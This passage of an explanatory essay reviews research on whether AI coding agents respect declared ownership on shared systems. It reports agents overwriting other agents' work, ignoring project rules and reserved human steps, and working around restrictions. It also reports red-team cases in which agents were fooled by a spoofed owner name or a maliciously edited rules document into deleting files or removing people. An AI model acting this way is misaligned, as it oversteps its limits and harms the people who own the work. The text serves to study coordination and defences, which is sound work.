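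The more flexible arrangement was better at identifying which pairs could work at the same time, but it stopped 46 of its 90 runs because an agent tried to change something outside its declared scope. In 45 of those 46, the declaration included the right file but not the right part of it, and 15 of the attempted changes were within ten lines of a declared part. Agents could not request more scope once they had started working.

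Nikolaev proposes adding a way to do this, which would also be useful on Maria's server. An agent compressing photographs there might discover that it also has to change the page that displays them. It should be able to check who owns that page and whether anyone is working on it, then extend its claim or ask, instead of stopping halfway or making the change anyway.

The trial's 30 pairs came from just seven tasks in three Python projects. The improvement from reserving everything was about 27 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 10 to 60. The model requests ran one after another, so the study can't show how much time working in parallel would save.

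### Agents that serve different programmers

CooperBench agents know they have a partner, but an agent on a shared system may not know that anyone else is working there. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in November. They gave two agents separate requests, as if from different programmers, and each agent normally saw only its own request.

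The test has 155 pairs of requests. In 85 pairs, the obvious solutions clash because they change the same code in incompatible ways. In the other 70, separate pieces of code have to fit together. A single solution could satisfy both requests in every case. Claude Opus 4.8 tried 85 of the 155 pairs, with these success rates:

| Arrangement | Clashing solutions | Pieces that must fit together |
|---|---|---|
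| One agent has both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents work one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents work at the same time, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| As above, but each knows the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| They can also exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| They can exchange messages and see each other's request | 56% | 83% |

Six other combinations of coding program and model showed the same drop when two agents worked at the same time without knowing about each other. Telling Opus 4.8 only that another agent existed made no significant difference. The best of four messaging setups reached 32% on clashing solutions, still far below the single agent. One reason is that agents read messages too late. They read only 21–23% of them before their first edit and left about a third unread.

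Seeing the other agent's request helped much more. In that arrangement, agents named an owner for the disputed code in 85% of conversations about clashing solutions. Runs with a named owner succeeded 61% of the time, against 29% for the rest. This is encouraging for ownership, but Mediratta and colleagues didn't assign owners at random, so agents may have found it easier to agree on one when the task was easier. The comparison group may also be tiny, with only seven or eight runs, if the figures come from one run for each of the 50 clashing pairs that Opus 4.8 tried. In 15% of conversations, one agent did all the work while the other withdrew.

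A record of who changed what can even lead agents to overwrite each other's work more often. When agents worked one after the other, they overwrote their predecessor's work in 30% of handovers if they could see the edit history, and in 15% if they couldn't. The transcripts suggest that agents compared the earlier edits with their own request and took them for failed attempts at it. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same code as existing behavior and built on it. The history showed the other agent's edits but not the request behind them, which is another reason for Maria to record a purpose beside each owner's name.

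### Sub-agents that start over

A main agent can also divide a job among helpers, called sub-agents. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 programming tasks. Each agent did every task once with sub-agents and once without, giving 2,124 runs. With sub-agents, the agents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Depending on the agent, the share of tasks solved fell by as much as 11.9 percentage points or rose by as much as 2.3. The results were better on the longest tasks.

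Li and colleagues reviewed all 1,062 runs with sub-agents and recorded 804 coordination failures. The largest group, with 213, involved agents changing the same or related files without coordination. In just 25 cases, a replacement sub-agent started again without its predecessor's findings, but this category covers only retries, not all duplicated work. In one run, the main agent kept relaunching a stalled design task with the same instructions. After four attempts, it reached the deadline with a project settings file and no program. A lease would only have freed the task for the next attempt, whereas a progress line like the one in Maria's task entry would have given each replacement somewhere to start.

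There were also 16 cases in which nobody was assigned a necessary part of the work. In one, Kimi Code assigned five sub-agents to parsers, documentation, examples and other parts of a software package, but none to its central module. The finished package failed every official test.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) similarly finds a small gain on randomly chosen tasks, at several times the cost, and a larger gain on hard ones. The gain shrank with newer models because a single agent increasingly checks its own work and divides up its code. Maria can therefore avoid many of these problems by opening a second session only when the job needs one.

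### From pairs of agents to a person and an agent

Some of these findings apply to both people and programs. A stalled holder of either kind can overwrite newer changes, and a released claim doesn't show that the task is finished. But the success rates measure only how particular models behaved with other models. None of the experiments included a person like Maria, who might answer a message within a minute or not until the next day.

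The benchmarks also treat both agents' requests as equally important, whereas Maria can overrule the agent on her own server. An agent in CooperBench or in Mediratta and colleagues' tests gets credit for getting work done, but none for leaving something alone because it belongs to somebody else. The results are therefore better evidence about coordination than about deference. They give some reason to expect that an agent may fail to use a declaration available to it, but they can't show how often it would knowingly take over a person's work.

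Leases need adjusting for people. A program can easily renew a claim every 20 minutes, but Maria won't, and she will sometimes start a job without claiming it. Before claiming a task, the agent should look for recent changes and unfinished work as well as existing claims. If Maria's claim has expired, the agent should ask her whether she is still working on the task, since she may only be at lunch.

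## Whether AI agents respect declared ownership

Maria's declaration helps only if the agent acts on it. An agent can fail to defer at four steps:

| Step | How it could fail on Maria's server |
|---|---|
| **Finding the declaration** | The agent never opens the file and creates a second backup job |
| **Recognizing what it covers** | The agent reads the backup entry but doesn't connect it with a request to "save copies of the photographs" |
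| **Holding back** | The agent knows the backup is Maria's and replaces her script anyway |
| **Getting a response** | The agent leaves a failed backup to Maria, who never repairs it |

No study appears to cover all four steps with a person who owns part of the system. Most of the research is about whether coding agents follow a project's written rules, and few of those rules require an agent to leave work to somebody else.

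### Finding the declaration

In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four coding agents 106 reported problems to fix in 49 open-source projects with rules about AI contributions. Some projects banned them, while others required contributors to disclose AI use, run certain checks or leave a step to a human. When the relevant rule wasn't in a file that loads automatically, agents working without reminders opened the file containing it in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%). Agents committed 248 violations in runs without reminders, and in 242 of those cases they had never opened the policy.

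Agents often break a project's documented rules even when told to read the documentation first. Truong, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, turned the documentation of 12 projects into 823 rules that a program can check. They told agents where the documents were and to read them first, but the agents searched for rules in only 28.9% of runs and broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. Collecting the rules in one local file raised compliance by only 8.75% on average, so most violations had a cause other than difficulty finding the rules.

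This complicates the advice to keep one declaration and have every instruction file point to it, because the agent still has to open the declaration file. The program that starts the agent could copy the declaration into the agent's instructions each time, and Maria would still have only one file to edit.

Many agents load AGENTS.md and similar files automatically, but much of the research on these files doesn't measure whether agents obey them. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) compared the resources an agent used on the same tasks with and without the file. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, report the result as reductions of 28.6% in running time and 16.6% in tokens. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared three ways of giving two agents a project's context, and measured efficiency and whether the code passed hidden tests. According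 to Voria and colleagues, a study by Gloaguen and colleagues found that success was slightly higher with files written by developers and slightly lower with files written by a language model, and that costs were about 20% higher.

Gloaguen and colleagues also found that agents used a tool far more often when the file named it, so the files influence behavior. But none of these measurements would detect an agent that finished a task quickly and correctly while duplicating someone else's work.

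### Recognizing what an entry covers

Nobody appears to have tested this step on its own, for example by giving agents a declaration and a list of requests and asking which entry covers each request. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to find weaknesses in six agents that had email accounts, could run commands and talked with people on the chat service Discord. Each agent had an "owner", here meaning the person who set it up and controlled it, but other people could also send it requests.

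The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as nothing looked obviously harmful. They listed and moved files, and one gave a researcher records of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email but disclosed it when asked for the whole email. An agent on Maria's server might likewise refuse to touch "the backups" and then delete an unfamiliar folder that contains them.

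Two agents, Doug and Mira, had the same owner, and each received a request to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later posted summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems. Mira then asked their owner how cautious to be, as an agent should when a boundary is unclear.

Shapira and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a representation of whom the agent serves, who else its actions affect and what it owes each of them. The agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most urgently, recently or forcefully. Their instructions named an owner, but they couldn't always recognize that person. When a researcher adopted the owner's display name in an existing channel, the agent compared account numbers and refused to cooperate. But in a new private channel, it accepted the false name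 and deleted its own memory and configuration files. Before Maria's agent accepts a change of ownership from her, it needs a reliable way to confirm that she sent the message.

Most of these cases were deliberate attacks on early software, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. The agents also respected some boundaries. One refused to alter email records directly, even though it shared storage with the mail server and a researcher repeatedly pressed it to do so.

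An agent can also apply a rule too widely. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a 278-word rules file. One rule called for idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, and another limited agents to exactly what the task specified. The tasks didn't call for the keys. Three agents followed the task, but Codex CLI added the keys, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. The size of the drop depends partly on Dhuri's choice to write tests that favored the task. Maria's declaration may also contain conflicting rules, because it requires security fixes within two days but reserves restarts for her. She should state which takes priority if a fix needs a restart while she is away.

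### Holding back

The nearest thing to a direct test of a declared boundary is NP-Bench, a benchmark for agents working on the same code that Muku (2026) presents in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*. It compares three arrangements:

- **No coordination.** The agents have no information about each other's work.
- **A late warning.** Once an agent changes a file, others that depend on it learn that a teammate "may be editing" it.
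- **A plan in advance.** Before starting, each agent learns which files it may edit, or exactly how a teammate's change will affect its own work. The plan also sets the order for combining the changes.

In a scripted simulation of nine scenarios, the combined code worked in one without coordination, four with a late warning and all nine with a plan. Muku then tested live agents on a case in which one agent changed an invoice amount from dollars to cents while another wrote code that used the amount. The combined code failed in every run without coordination or with a late warning. With a plan, it worked in all 15 runs with Claude Opus 4.8, all five with GPT-5-Codex and three of five with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The plan was both earlier and more detailed than the warning, so the experiment can't show whether timing or detail made the difference.

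In a separate test, five agents worked from a plan that included an instruction to stay out of a file belonging to another agent. None of them edited the file, and several noted that they were leaving it alone "as coordinated". This is encouraging, but with only five runs, the true rate of violations could be as high as 52% (the upper limit of an exact 95% confidence interval). The test also covered only one leading model and a simple boundary.

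Yang and colleagues found much less restraint. When a project reserved a step for a human, none of the four agents left that step to a human in any of their unaided runs, of which each agent completed nine or ten. When the researchers copied a project's ban on AI contributions into a file that loads automatically, three agents never refused to contribute, and GPT-5.5 refused in three of 30 runs. After a message that named the broken rule and asked for a fix, GPT-5.5 withdrew none of its 30 banned contributions, and the most compliant agent withdrew seven of 30. In 90–100% of cases, the same kind of message got agents to run checks they had skipped.

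The two studies' results may differ because they asked agents to give up different things. Muku's agents could put their work in another file and still finish the task. Yang and colleagues' agents had to abandon a task that a user had just given them, and they may have put the user's request ahead of the project's rule. AGENTS.md also gives explicit user requests priority. The models and tasks were different too, so this explanation is only a guess. If it is right, a declaration should give the agent another way to succeed. Maria's backup entry does this by asking the agent to check the age of the latest copy and alert her if it is too old. She could add that an accurate report counts as finishing the job.

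Voria and colleagues studied ordinary projects, using programs to check 2,053 instructions from agents' context files against the code changes that agents later made. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant change and 37.3% in none. Since tools normally load these files at the start of a session, many of the failures probably happened after the agent had received the instruction. The study can't show whether the agent misjudged what the instruction covered or disregarded it.

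The percentages are approximate. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes to check, and only 71.3% of a sample of the checking programs did exactly what they should. The researchers also didn't test agents without the files, so agents might have done some of what the instructions said anyway. Most of the instructions probably concerned code, tests or documentation, because about three-quarters of the set the researchers drew from did.

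Similar behavior can occur outside tests of coding rules. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

### Deferring to an owner who never acts

An agent can respect every boundary and still let harm happen. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Each team had a manager that divided the work and eight coders that each built one part.

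With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The difference was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but only about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of the five models, at three points. More capable models were therefore not consistently better or worse at working in teams.

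The transcripts suggest a reason for the sepsis result. Team members tested the whole program less often than single agents did. When they noticed harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's responsibility. Differences in testing, noticing and trying to fix problems statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents, although the link was weaker on the news task.

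The most reliable remedy Srinivasan and colleagues tried was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to give the whole team a written statement of the safety requirements. On the sepsis task, making every coder personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap, and neither did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager.

The reporting failure is a problem for Maria because her declaration relies on reporting. But the manager was another copy of the same model, and a person who would suffer from the failure might respond differently. The study also uses the single agent's choice as its standard, even though no program could meet both goals. Still, the study gives Maria a good reason to add an owner for the site as a whole. That owner should regularly check that visitors can use the site and that a backup restores it, and should have the authority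 to fix problems between domains.

A related failure can happen when one agent passes unfinished work to another. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied this in 1,296 invented office episodes. A reviewing agent first identified an unmet requirement, such as a security approval needed before sending a document outside the company. The researchers then had a model write a handoff note in one of several ways, and a separate model call chose an action from the note without access to the full policy. Their main results include these conditions:

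| How the note presents the requirement | Notes that weaken or lose it | Episodes with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| States it directly | 0% | 0% |
| "Ownership deferral": leaves the approval to a later, unnamed party | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarizes it several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Summarizes it but keeps fixed fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fits it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeats that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
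| Cites an earlier, similar case | 38.3% | 24.2% |

In the paper's example, a note describes the missing approval as "a formality" to complete later. The acting agent acknowledges that approval is missing but asks to send the document anyway.

"Ownership deferral" is nearly the opposite of the deference Maria needs, because it leaves nobody in particular with the duty to get the approval. But the 60.8% figure probably overstates the danger for an agent that can investigate, because the acting agent was instructed to treat the note as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it.

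When Sun and colleagues instead told it to check for authorization, the rate of forbidden actions on one set of damaged notes fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. The rate fell to zero when the researchers restored four facts to the notes: that the action must stop, what is missing, who can approve it and what to do meanwhile. It was also zero when they restored everything except the approver's name, but 7.0% when they left out only the stop label. An explicit prohibition therefore seems to restrain an agent better than an owner's name does. Maria needs both, because an agent that reads only "Do not create another backup job" won't know whom to contact when the backup fails.

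### Advice and enforcement

A declaration that the agent reads is advice. Maria can also enforce parts of it with permissions.

Dhuri tested enforcement by placing a gate in front of a practice service. The gate was a filter that used no language model and blocked and recorded forbidden requests. Agents tried to cross a boundary in five of 90 steps, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked all 11 of their requests. All five attempts came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. An error in the test script left the gate on in most runs meant to show the file's effect, so the study is weak evidence about whether the file discourages agents from making forbidden requests. It is still good evidence that a gate can block requests it covers.

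*Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that couldn't enforce its own boundary. It announced more than a dozen times that it was "done responding", but it couldn't block incoming messages and replied whenever someone new addressed it. In another case, a researcher persuaded the agent to follow rules in an online document, then edited the document to add a list of "banned members". The agent obeyed and removed people from the chat server. Maria should therefore prevent her agent and outsiders from editing her declaration, even if they can read it.

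Enforcement can stop the agent from deleting a backup, but it can't make Maria create one. It can also block useful help. If the site goes down while she is asleep, an agent without permission to start the application can only send messages. Even boundaries set in good faith can be slightly wrong, as many were in the Claim Plane trial.

Advice can explain its purpose and allow exceptions, but it depends on the agent finding it, understanding it and holding back. A combination makes sense because a lock still works when the agent misreads the declaration, while the declaration can cover situations that would be hard to program. Maria could divide the work between them like this:

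- **Block what would be hard to undo.** The agent's account can't delete backups or change the declaration.
- **Advise where judgment is useful.** The agent keeps permission to start copies of the application, and the declaration limits when it may do so.
- **Watch for inaction.** A separate alarm alerts Maria when the latest backup is too old. If she doesn't respond within a day, it contacts a named deputy.

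The deputy covers the case where everyone knows who owns the backup but the owner does nothing. Neither a lock nor an agent that respects ownership can solve this. The declaration should give the deputy authority to take over beforehand, so that the agent doesn't have to judge for itself when a forced takeover is justified.

The drawback of combining permissions with text is that the two can stop matching. If Maria gives the agent a new domain but forgets to change its access, the agent will own work it can't do. If she takes a domain back but leaves the permission in place, the agent can still act there by mistake. She should review both on the same date.

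### Could better agents infer who owns what?

More capable agents might need declarations less, because they could infer some ownership from other evidence. A nightly job in Maria's account suggests that she looks after the backups, and a history of her changes to the number of copies suggests that she owns that setting too. Maria's agent should check the server for existing work even when it has a declaration.

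But some facts about ownership can't be inferred from the system itself. Muku tested a similar problem with two interchangeable login modules. The team had approved one of them, but the code didn't show which. Both a leading model and a small one repeated the earlier mistake in every run without a record of the decision, but in none of their five runs each with it. The stronger model had no advantage because it couldn't infer the decision from the code. Similarly, a backup job can show that Maria once took on the backups but not whether she still checks them.

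More capable models haven't reliably shown more restraint, either. Yang and colleagues considered GPT-5.5 the strongest of their four models, but it was the only one that never withdrew a banned contribution. Newer models may behave differently. By October 2026, Dhuri was testing Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but not on whether they would withdraw finished work.

A more capable agent could still make declarations much easier to maintain. It could inspect the server, draft an entry for each domain and ask Maria about the ones it couldn't work out. She would then write very little, but she would still have to confirm what she intends to look after.

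### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have compared people and agents sharing a live system with and without ownership declarations. Such an experiment could give each of many administrators a small working server and an agent for several weeks, and randomly assign each server to one of four arrangements:

| | Broad access for the agent | Access limited by domain |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral file** | Neither advice nor enforcement | Enforcement only |
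| **Ownership declaration** | Advice only | Both |

The neutral file would be as long as the declaration but contain nothing about owners. Dhuri used a similar file to separate the effect of particular rules from the effect of giving an agent more text.

The researchers would also introduce the same events on every server. An administrator might ask the agent to install updates that an automatic updater already handles, or a backup might fail while the administrator is away. They would then count:

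- **Duplication:** jobs that repeat work another party is already doing.
- **Conflict:** occasions when one party reverses the other's setting without agreement.
- **Gaps:** hours in which a domain is not in its intended state and nobody is working on it.

An agent that did nothing would score perfectly on the first two counts, so the researchers should also record how long the agent waits in an emergency and how often it asks unnecessary questions. They should log whether it received the declaration, which entry it thought applied, what it did next and whether the owner responded. They could then trace a second backup job to one of these four steps.

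The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose a duplicate job appeared on 30% of servers without a declaration and 10% of servers with a declaration. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 62 servers in each group. Gaps may take months to appear, so measuring them would probably take a longer study.
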